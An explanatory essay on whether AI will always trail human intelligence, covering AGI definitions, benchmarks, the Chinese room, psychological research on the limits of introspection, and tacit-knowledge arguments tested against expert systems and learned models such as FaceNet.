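# Will artificial intelligence always trail human intelligence, and do people know their own minds well enough to judge?

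## What it means for AI to trail or surpass people

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do things that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, translating, proving theorems or writing programs. People have disagreed since the 1950s about how far such systems can go. Some hold that machines will always fall short of the human mind. Others expect machines to match and then surpass it, or think that in some respects they already have. Two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it trails or surpasses people, because the answer depends on which people and tasks are compared, at what date, and whether only results count or also how the system reaches them.

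### Three claims in "always trail"

The sentence "AI will always trail human intelligence" can stand for any of these:

1. AI is behind people now.
2. AI will stay behind for a long time.
3. AI must stay behind, whatever anyone builds.

The claim that AI currently trails people is about measured performance. A fair comparison refutes it if some existing system does at least as well as the people in question on the tasks in question. The claim can also be true when made and become false later. The neuroscientist Christof Koch wrote in 2015, in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, that machines remained far from the general ability of an ordinary person, who can drive a car, ski down a mountain, talk about almost anything and plan for retirement. Whether that is still true has to be assessed separately.

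The claim that AI will trail people for a long time is too vague to test until someone specifies how long. Once a date is set, only a machine that catches up before then can refute the claim, though forecasts can make it more or less likely. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, report an October 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047. Respondents to a similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. Because the collective estimate shifted by 13 years between the two surveys, neither date is strong evidence of when machines will catch up.

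That AI must stay behind is a claim about possibility. One machine that caught up would refute it. Short of that, a critic can attack the argument for it, though a bad argument may still have a true conclusion. No run of failures can establish it: a worldwide ban on research could keep AI behind for ever without showing that it had to be. Koch kept the two matters apart. In the article that put machines so far behind, he also wrote that there was "no discernible principle" to prevent an AI more intelligent than any person alive. (This is weaker than a proof that no barrier exists. He could see none.)

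Claims of impossibility also differ in what they rule out. Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun wrote, in a passage that Bergmann and Downie quote, that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". This claim covers only systems that learn solely from language. A machine that also learned from cameras, or from its own trial and error, could match people without contradicting it.

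### Performance, mechanism and understanding

What a system can do (its capability), how it does it (its mechanism), and whether it understands or experiences anything are separate questions. Suppose a machine answers every question that a physician can answer, and answers better. It may not reason as physicians do, and it may understand nothing of medicine, but its answers would still be better.

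Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) examine nine proposed definitions of human-level AI in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper. They recommend judging a system by capability alone, so it need not think like a human or be conscious. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives more attention to mechanism. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" that works by non-human means, and argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it. Mechanism can affect capability, because two systems with equal scores today may perform differently on unfamiliar problems if one has a general method and the other relies on remembered answers. However, a strange mechanism does not count as a shortfall in performance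 if it keeps working.

The best-known argument about understanding is the Chinese room, which the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagines himself alone in a room, following a program written in English that tells him how to answer strings of Chinese characters with other strings. He does this so well that people outside think he speaks Chinese, but he doesn't understand any of it. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so he concludes that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes many replies. The most common is that although the man doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system of man, rulebook and notes does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and notes and still not know what the Chinese word for hamburger means.

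Whoever wins that exchange, Searle's argument sets no limit on what a program can do, because he assumes that the room's answers are correct and denies only that it understands them. The mathematician Alan Turing had described a similar arrangement in 1948, a "paper machine" for chess, in which a person follows written steps that produce chess moves. The person need not know the rules, or even that a game is going on, and can still win if the moves are good enough.

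### Which people, which tasks

Chess also shows how much the verdict depends on the choice of opponent. In 1997 Deep Blue, a computer built by IBM, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A far weaker program could have beaten the median adult, who plays chess badly or not at all. Morris and colleagues set a harder test by comparing a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. They place Deep Blue at or above the 99th percentile of such adults. They reserve "superhuman" for systems that outperform every human, a rating they give to two later chess programs, Stockfish and AlphaZero.

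An organised group is harder to beat than the best individual. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a demanding standard in which AI must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. In chess, such a group could consult the programs available in 2010 and spend the decade writing a better one, so Stockfish's lead over every individual player does not show that it would beat the group.

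Comparing people with AI makes sense only if there is a limit on the technology people can use, because a person who copies Stockfish's moves plays exactly as well as Stockfish. Genewein and colleagues argue that, without a limit, people could reach any level on any task by building a superior AI and giving it the task. But an unaided person is not always the right comparison either. Morris and colleagues point out that comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids reveals little about whether the car is safe enough. Models also use tools, and their scores depend on the harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions during a test. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) compare this to calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator.

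Stockfish can only play chess. It cannot write a letter or plan a holiday, so it trails nearly everyone on most tasks. But comparing performance on "most tasks" requires a list of tasks, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that there is no agreed list and no agreed way to combine abilities into one result. Researchers also disagree about whether to include physical tasks. Morris and colleagues leave them out, while the psychologist Gary Marcus included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen among his five tests of general intelligence.

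The broadest way to compare AI with people is across every task. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives its top grade of generality only to a system that can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. This standard favours the sceptic, because an AI that fails at a single task still trails people. No individual person would meet it either. Morris and colleagues observe that people also perform unevenly across tasks and still count as generally intelligent.

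### AGI and superintelligence

AI that matches people across a broad range of cognitive tasks is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, in an article on military technology, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, arrived at it independently in 2001. Definitions differ on which people AI must match and on which tasks. For Genewein and colleagues, AGI matches median individuals on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Under that standard, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains, a system must reach parity across the full range of abilities, so great strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star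 goal of AI research* (2025) lists a much stricter definition by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, under which an AI must surpass the smartest humans at all cognitive skills.

So people can reach opposite verdicts on the same system. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGI because they could handle such a wide range of topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues called the same generation of models only "emerging" AGI, mostly because they defined AGI differently, requiring reliable correctness as well as breadth.

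Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform large groups of experts, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) likewise describes intellectual feats beyond any person or group of people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) considers the term more useful than AGI, which it treats as a vague goalpost. That view has some merit, because once a machine outdoes every group of unaided people at nearly everything, it matters little whether the comparison was with a median adult or an expert. There may be no point at which AI simply equals people. Genewein and colleagues judge that current models already exceed people in many respects but are not general enough to count as AGI, so they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

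### Language models and benchmarks

Most of the systems in the present dispute are large language models. These are neural networks, mathematical functions with a huge number of adjustable values (parameters), and they are first trained to predict text. The network takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the piece that did come next. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The program shifts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty. After an enormous number of these corrections, the network can continue almost any text fluently, which has required it to absorb much of what its training text contains, including facts and patterns of argument.

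Developers then usually train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers or actions, a procedure scores them, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may reflect what human raters prefer, or they may come from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. Unlike text prediction, which rewards matching what people wrote, an automatic check rewards success by any method. The source of the scores therefore matters to the question of whether human ability sets a ceiling for AI.

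Researchers compare results using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) lists several common ones, including GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and notes that people treat performance across such sets as evidence for or against general intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet objected to that interpretation in 2019. He argued that a benchmark measures skill, and that with enough training data a developer can produce skill without any general ability to reason. A simpler problem is that the questions and answers may have been in the model's training data, so Burnell and colleagues want test questions that stay private.

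An AI that scores 80% on a set of tasks may trail or surpass people. To find out which, researchers have to give people the same tasks. The measured performance of a specified group of people is called a human baseline. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions as the AI.

### Where self-knowledge comes in

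To choose the tasks for such a comparison, people need a view of what human minds do. Their knowledge of their own minds is therefore one source of the *standard* by which they measure machines. People also use this knowledge as a *blueprint* for building machines and as a *premise* in arguments that machines must fall short.

The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer project, which gave artificial intelligence its name, rested on a conjecture, quoted by Bergmann and Downie, that people could describe learning and every other feature of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. If builders depend on such descriptions, a machine will trail wherever people cannot describe what they do. Koch still saw such an obstacle in 2015, when he called it an embarrassing fact that nobody understands what "intelligence" means. But language models learn from examples and scores, so nobody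 has to write down how a person composes a sentence.

Some arguments use self-knowledge as a premise, reasoning roughly that people can do something no program can, so programs must fall short. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from 1965 onwards that formal rules for manipulating symbols could not capture key features of human mental life, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose appeals to Gödel's theorem on the limits of formal systems. Both arguments need a true account of people as well as of machines. Searle's argument concerns understanding rather than performance, but it relies on self-knowledge more directly, since its evidence is his own report that in the room he would understand no Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics answer that intuitions about such a case are unreliable.

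Errors in the standard can make a machine seem either closer to people or further behind them than it is. *A Definition of AGI* takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model that sorts human cognitive abilities into broad domains, and Burnell and colleagues draw theirs from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. If a list omits an ability that people use without noticing, a machine could equal them on every test and still trail them. A machine could also fail a test of something that only a human brain needs, without being any less capable overall. Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to artificial systems, and they expect to find processes in those systems that people do not possess.

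## How well people know their own minds

People make at least four kinds of claim about their own minds. They report current experience ("I have a headache"), give causes for their behaviour ("I took the job for the money"), explain how their skills work ("I stay upright on a bicycle by shifting my weight") and rate their abilities ("I am good at mental arithmetic"). Someone can be right about one of these and wrong about the others, so each kind needs its own evidence. Among arguments about machines, Searle's Chinese room relies on a report of current experience, while the Dartmouth conjecture relies on descriptions of how skills work.

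Introspection means learning about one's own mental states or processes by attending to them rather than by observing behaviour. People notice headaches this way. They can also gain self-knowledge without introspection, for example by finding out from their exam marks that they are good at arithmetic, as a teacher would.

### Current experience

Philosophers have often treated people's judgements about their own current experience as almost immune to error. Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2008 that people make gross mistakes about it, even when they are calm and paying attention. For example, people see sharply only in a small area at the centre of their vision, but many go through life believing that they see a wide area clearly all at once. A person can test this by drawing a playing card without looking at it, holding it out to one side at arm's length, and bringing it slowly inwards while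 staring straight ahead. Most people have to bring the card surprisingly close to the centre before they can name it.

A defender of introspection can answer that the card test measures what the eyes pick up, not what seeing is like. Perhaps the whole scene does seem clear, and people are wrong only in believing that they could read a card anywhere in it. No instrument measures the experience itself, so this reply is hard to refute and just as hard to confirm.

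Schwitzgebel's work on dreams gets round the problem by comparing reports with other reports. In 1942 the psychologist W. C. Middleton found that 70.7% of 277 American college students claimed to see colours in their dreams rarely or never. Schwitzgebel put the same questions to 124 students in 2001, and far more of them reported colour. Unless dreams had changed in sixty years, many people in one group or the other were wrong about a basic feature of their own dreams. (They were describing dreams from memory, however, so this counts more against reports of past experience than against reports of the present.)

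The psychologist Russell Hurlburt tries to rely on memory as little as possible. His participants carry a beeper that sounds at random moments. At each beep they note what they were experiencing just before it, and an interviewer questions them about the notes within a day. In a study published in 2008, Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt sampled ten moments from each of 30 students. Inner speech occurred in about a quarter of the moments, but some students had none. Hurlburt also finds that people who are sure they think in words may report hardly any words when the beeper sounds.

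In a 2007 book, Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel examined one woman's reports of what she was experiencing each time a beeper sounded, and still disagreed about how far to trust them. They agree that people's general descriptions of their inner lives are poor evidence. This is a problem for arguments based on how human thinking seems to the thinker, because they nearly always start from a general description rather than a record of particular moments.

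### The causes of behaviour

People readily explain why they chose a job or liked a film. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gathered experiments in which such explanations were wrong and added several of their own. Experimenters usually change one detail of a situation for some people and not for others. If the groups then behave differently, the detail caused it, whatever the participants believe, and the experimenters can ask whether they noticed its effect.

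In one of the new studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some pairs were meant to influence a later answer. Memorising "ocean–moon", for example, should make people more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked about the pairs directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect, but these reports did not match the actual influence. For some words nobody reported an effect, and for another, more than twice as many students reported one as had probably been influenced.

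A better-known study is also easier to criticise. Fifty-two passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concede that people may have denied it to avoid looking foolish. They also suggest that shoppers wait to choose until they have seen the later items. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that, if so, position acts only indirectly, through the order in which people inspect the stockings. A shopper who says she compared the pairs for quality may then be telling the truth.

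Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their behaviour by judging which causes would be plausible, rather than by observing the actual causes. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving women the file of a job applicant. They varied five details: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether she had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee at the interview or had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated the applicant in four ways and then estimated how far each detail had affected her ratings. Observers who had never seen the file guessed how such details would affect their own judgement. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none, and a negative number means the two tend to move in opposite directions.

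| Rating of the applicant | Readers' reports compared with true effects | Readers' reports compared with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

The readers were right about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers did just as well (.98), since everyone knows that a good academic record suggests intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report shows introspection only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has just a general description of the situation. This is a good test, but the study applies it loosely. Each correlation covers only five details, and the figures are averages across readers, so they would not reveal a reader who knew that, unlike most people, she warms to someone who spills coffee.

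Nisbett and Wilson say that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results cannot show how often people are wrong in daily life. They accept that people will often be right, as when a man knows that he dislikes a stranger because the stranger has just hit him.

A confabulation is a false explanation of one's own behaviour that the speaker believes. The most vivid cases come from split-brain patients, whose surgeons cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. After the operation, a picture that appears briefly on the patient's left reaches only the right hemisphere, and in most patients only the left hemisphere controls speech. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken's claw on his right and a snow scene on his left, then had him choose related pictures. He picked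 a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked why, he answered that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The hemisphere that produced this answer had not received the snow scene.

Gazzaniga thinks that the left hemisphere constructs explanations in this way in everybody. P.S. alone cannot establish that, because an intact brain passes on the information that his lacked. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to produce confabulation in people with healthy brains. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, one pair at a time:

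1. The participant pointed to the face that they found more attractive.
2. The experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid one across the table.
3. The participant picked it up and, on some trials, explained the choice.

For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each photograph and used a conjuring trick to hand over the face the participant had just rejected. The researchers excluded two participants who saw how the trick worked, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. The researchers then interviewed everyone, explained the trick, and let anyone with suspicions pick out the faces that might have been swapped. Including these brought the total to no more than 26%. People noticed more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but no more often when the two faces were less alike.

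Participants' explanations were as detailed, emotional and confident for choices they had not made as for choices they had made. Some cited features that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as praising a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn face. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a swap.

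Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call this effect "choice blindness" and present it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work. The method has the advantage that it can expose a particular person's false explanation, whereas the earlier studies mostly compared groups. The effect is also robust. Three earlier versions on a computer screen produced total detection rates between 19% and 37%. When the same researchers later let people taste jam or smell tea and then secretly switched the samples, people detected no more than a third of the switches. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extends the method to investments and pensions.

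It is less clear what the swaps reveal about introspection. A person who has lost track of which face they chose will naturally justify the one in their hand, so the failure may begin in attention or memory. Johansson and colleagues draw no conclusion about the mechanism, and they have no doubt that most participants would have caught the swaps if asked to look for them. The experiment shows that people can invent a reason without noticing any difference from giving a real one, but it doesn't measure what share of everyday reasons people invent.

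Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, but for some of the choices, a trained interviewer guided the participant through a detailed description of how they had chosen. Participants detected 80% of the swaps in these cases. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with the right help. The second claim is less certain than the first, because a person has to remember which face they picked to detect a swap, and a long description of the choice could strengthen that memory even if it got the reasons wrong.

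### How skills work

People can often do something well without being able to say how they do it, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge. An experiment Norman Maier published in 1931, described by Nisbett and Wilson, shows this for problem solving. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. After they had found the easy solutions, he asked for another. When they were stuck, he walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it while holding the other.

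They had little idea where the solution had come from. One said, "It just dawned on me," and a psychology professor described a sudden image of monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Even these reports are doubtful. Maier gave some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one, and all of them credited the useless hint and denied that the moving cord had helped.

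K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who used verbal reports to study problem solving, replied in 1980 that such failures come from asking the wrong question. They argued that people can report what they are currently attending to, but not steps that never enter attention, so they have to guess when asked afterwards why an idea arrived. They therefore recommended that psychologists ask people to think aloud as they work, without explaining anything. A person multiplying 36 by 24 might say "four sixes are twenty-four, carry the two", and a listener can follow the calculation step by step.

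This defence has good support. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 comparisons of people who spoke while they worked with people who worked in silence, covering nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had no measurable effect on performance. Asking people to describe or explain their thoughts did change it, usually for the better, which suggests that explaining takes mental work beyond reporting what is already in mind. But think-aloud reports still leave much out, since a person multiplying can say that four sixes are twenty-four but cannot say how the twenty-four came to mind.

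People also overestimate how much they could explain. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002, first with 16 graduate students at Yale, and named it the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell over the course of these steps.

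Asking people how a zip works tests self-knowledge only indirectly, because it reveals errors about what they know rather than about how their minds work. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, note that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately than their knowledge of devices. Someone who thinks they can list the steps for baking a cake usually can. One reason for the difference, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. The same confusion would make a skilled person feel that they understand their own skill.

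Some of the illusion may come from how researchers measure it. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, raise the possibility that first ratings are too high because people misread the question. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, had 327 people rate their understanding of six devices twice. Between the ratings, some tried to explain one device, while others copied out a description of a room. The copiers' ratings also fell, by about half as much as the explainers' ratings, so part of the usual drop comes from answering twice. People who tried to explain one device also lowered their ratings of the other five. A further experiment with 264 people found the same effect between subjects as different as zips and snow. Failing to explain one thing seems to lower people's confidence in their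 knowledge generally, not just in their knowledge of that thing.

### How able one is

Ratings of one's own ability are easier to check, because a test supplies an independent score. In 2012, Philipp Alexander Freund and Nadine Kasten combined 154 results from 41 studies and found an average correlation of .33 between people's estimates of their cognitive ability and their test scores. In 2014, Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses, which covered a wide range of abilities, not only intellectual ones, and found an average correlation of .29.

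These figures are modest. If estimates and scores both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .33 means that someone who rates themselves above the median has about a 61% chance of scoring above it, compared with 50% by chance. The true relation is probably somewhat closer, since tests and ratings both contain random error, which lowers correlations. Zell and Krizan also found that people judge their specific abilities more accurately than their broad ones, and are more accurate when the task is familiar, simple and objectively scored. Asking people how good they are at mental arithmetic should therefore get a more accurate answer than asking how intelligent they are.

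A correlation does not show whether people rate themselves too high. If everyone overestimated their score by exactly ten points, the correlation between estimates and scores would be perfect. The best-known claim about overestimation is the Dunning–Kruger effect, which *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) describes as the tendency of most non-experts to overestimate their abilities. Popular accounts add that the least able overestimate most. Some of that pattern is a statistical artefact called regression to the mean. The people with the lowest scores on a test include many who had an unlucky day, so their estimates of themselves tend to be closer to the average than their scores are, even if they are no worse than others at judging themselves. Researchers still debate how much of the effect this explains.

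### Contents and processes

Nisbett and Wilson doubted people's knowledge of the processes that produce their thoughts, not of the contents of those thoughts. A person knows what they are attending to and what they currently sense, and knows more than any observer about their own emotions, opinions and plans. Hurlburt's beeper reports and Ericsson and Simon's think-aloud reports both describe such contents, which is a large part of why they fare better than answers to "why?" and "how?"

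People easily mistake the contents of their minds for the processes that produce them. An acquaintance of Nisbett and Wilson claimed to know exactly how he had just remembered his mother's maiden name: he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. But he could not say how he had remembered the uncle's surname. Similarly, the professor may well have had his image of monkeys, and it may even have helped him, but it need not have been the process that solved the problem.

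People also quickly forget what they used to think. George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high-school students' opinions on 30 issues, including the busing of schoolchildren to achieve racial integration. A week or two later they placed students who agreed about busing in small groups with a persuasive student, secretly working for the experimenters, who argued the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing ended up against it. The experimenters then asked everyone to recall their original opinions and warned that the answers would be checked. The students who had switched remembered having opposed busing all along. A control group had no trouble recalling their original opinions.

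In that study, the original questionnaire showed where the students' memories were wrong. The scientific study of minds differs from introspection in that a psychologist can compare what people say with what they did, or with what other people did in slightly different circumstances. The psychologist doesn't need better intuitions to do this. Nisbett and Wilson admit that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports, and that most of the details they expected to matter made no difference. They learned this by comparing groups. Research on vision has long worked in the same way. Converging lines make a drawing look deep. Nisbett and Wilson say it would be absurd to ask people how much they relied on the lines, but an experimenter can change them and measure how people's judgements of depth change.

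## Whether machines can acquire skills that people cannot explain

A cyclist who cannot say how she stays upright cannot tell a programmer either. Critics of AI have built a general argument on this observation:

1. Much of human intelligence is tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words.
2. What people cannot put into words, they cannot encode for a machine.
3. A machine has only what people have encoded in it.
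4. Therefore machines will lack much of human intelligence.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, but it concerns what a machine contains, not how well it performs. Deep Blue had nothing like Kasparov's feel for a position, and beat him by examining about 200 million positions a second. To show that machines will trail people, a critic also has to assume that nothing can substitute for tacit knowledge.

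### From Polanyi to Denning

The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a face they know from a million others, but usually cannot say how. *The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026) illustrates Polanyi's explanation with a portrait of the American journalist Ida B. Wells, which an artist assembled from many small photographs. Viewers rely on the small pictures to see Wells, but they stop seeing her face when they examine the pictures one by one. Polanyi thought that all skilled perception and action works like this. People rely on clues while attending to the whole. When they inspect the clues, they are no longer using them in the same way, so any list they make will be incomplete.

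He made a similar point about bicycles. A cyclist who leans at an angle θ while riding at speed *v* keeps her balance by following a curve of radius *r* = *v*²/(*g* tan θ), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At twice the speed, the radius must be four times as long. Cyclists conform to this rule without knowing it, and a beginner who memorises it still falls off.

Hubert Dreyfus used the idea to argue against AI. In 1980 he and his brother Stuart described five levels of skill, from beginner to expert. A beginner follows explicit rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, while an expert recognises a familiar situation and responds without following rules. In a 2024 column for Communications of the ACM, Peter Denning and B. Scot Rousse report that the brothers concluded that machines cannot reach expert level, because experts do not rely on rules and machines have no biological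 bodies. According to *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, Dreyfus also thought it mattered that computers have no childhood and no cultural practice.

The latest version of the argument comes from the computer scientist Denning (2027), in his book *Turing's Mistake*. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five domains of tacit knowledge that he thinks machine learning cannot capture: common sense, everyday dealings with other people and the environment, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture. He attributes all five limits to a "representation problem", because computers can process only physically encoded data and instructions, and tacit knowledge resists encoding. A virtuoso violinist, for instance, cannot describe to a pupil how to produce beautiful music.

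These domains raise more than one question. Denning's claim that a robot violinist could not grasp how a musician feels is about experience, which a robot might lack and still play superbly. But a machine that lacked common sense or performance skills would fail at tasks.

### What interviewing experts achieved

The experiments on self-knowledge described earlier support the first premise well. The second had its main practical test in the 1970s and 1980s, when companies and universities built expert systems, programs that give advice by applying rules obtained from human specialists. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote the answers down as if–then rules, and ran the rules on past cases. The engineer then showed the specialist the mistakes, the specialist suggested corrections, and they repeated the process.

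MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised on bacterial infections, acquired several hundred rules in this way. One rule applied when a patient had a primary infection of the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile site and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut. The program then identified the bacteria as *Bacteroides* with a confidence of 0.7. In a 1979 evaluation on ten cases of meningitis, outside specialists judged 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with between 42.5% and 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. That is a small test in a narrow field, but it shows that experts can sometimes state enough of what they know for a program to match them.

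Elsewhere, interviews with experts stalled. Edward Feigenbaum, who pioneered expert systems, reported that specialists would give a rule and then, when pressed, say that anyone who had seen enough cases would know it was not quite true. The knowledge threatened to turn into ten thousand exceptions. The Dreyfus brothers thought this happened because an expert who is asked for rules remembers the ones he learned as a beginner and no longer uses.

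Other researchers blamed expert systems' shortcomings on a lack of common sense, and in 1984 Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project to supply it. His team wrote everyday facts in a logical language that a computer could reason with. After 40 years Cyc held 25 million entries, but Denning and Rousse judge that even these could not make expert systems as good as experts. Denning concludes that people cannot state much of what makes them experts.

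Cyc's history supports a slightly different conclusion, that common sense may be impossible to write down in full even though each piece of it can be put into words. The New Atlantis' *Can Machines Have Common Sense?* gives the example of a coffee mug. Its owner knows that it would break if dropped from a window but not onto the carpet, that it would make a poor birthday present for his wife, and that it played no part in the French Revolution. He can easily state any of these facts, though he had never thought of most of them before. But there is no end to such facts, and he must also know which ones matter. When a draught blows through the room, the only relevant fact is that the mug can hold down his papers.

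The second premise is therefore roughly true if encoding a skill means describing it to a machine, because people cannot convey most of their skills that way. It is false of encoding in general. Few cyclists can write the equation for balancing a bicycle, but a physicist can, and an engineer can program it. Kurt Fenstermacher made the general point in a 2005 paper that someone's inability to explain a piece of knowledge does not imply that it has no formal representation. The paper's abstract appears in Meta-Guide's *Can artificial intelligence generate tacit knowledge?*

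### Learning from examples

The third premise fails outright, and Polanyi's own example shows how. In a 2021 column for Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati observes that people recognise faces but have no conscious theory of how they do it, so researchers who tried to program the skill got nowhere. They succeeded once the internet gave them plenty of labelled pictures. FaceNet, which Florian Schroff and two colleagues at Google described in 2015, learned as follows:

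1. The researchers collected between 100 and 200 million photographs of about eight million people, each labelled with the person's identity.
2. A neural network converted every photograph into 128 numbers, which fix a point in a 128-dimensional space. At first the points were meaningless.
3. The training program picked three photographs: two of the same person, *a* and *p*, and one of somebody else, *n*. It computed the penalty max(0, *d*(*a*,*p*)² − *d*(*a*,*n*)² + 0.2), where *d* is the distance between two points. The penalty is zero only if the stranger's squared distance from *a* exceeds that of the matching photograph by at least 0.2.
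4. The program adjusted the network's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, then repeated the process with other sets of three.
5. After training, FaceNet treated two new photographs as the same person if their points lay close enough together.

FaceNet learned to recognise faces from photographs that people had labelled by identity, without anyone telling it what distinguishes one face from another. People can say who is in a picture without being able to say how they know. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of photographs of public figures, FaceNet correctly judged whether two pictures showed the same person 99.63% of the time. Neeraj Kumar and colleagues had earlier measured people at 97.53% on closely cropped versions of the pictures. The benchmark doesn't measure how well people recognise their friends, which they do far better than they match strangers, but FaceNet's result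 still refutes the claim that machines can learn only what people can explain.

Denning and Rousse are well aware that language models learn from data. They answer that nobody can record tacit knowledge, so statistical inference from recorded data seems unlikely to reveal it. But a record of what people *do* with their knowledge may be enough. FaceNet's labels recorded the results of recognition and nothing about the method. Text contains similar traces of common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", readers know at once that "it" means the trophy, and if "big" becomes "small", they know that it means the suitcase. Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such sentences, the Winograd Schema Challenge, because he thought that solving them would take background knowledge. By 2019 language models scored about 90% on it, though no one had written the background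 knowledge down for them. (Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis and colleagues, who reviewed these results, doubted that the models had acquired common sense in general.)

A trained network meets Denning's requirement for representation because its parameters are physical encodings that a computer can process. People did not write these parameters and did not need to understand them.

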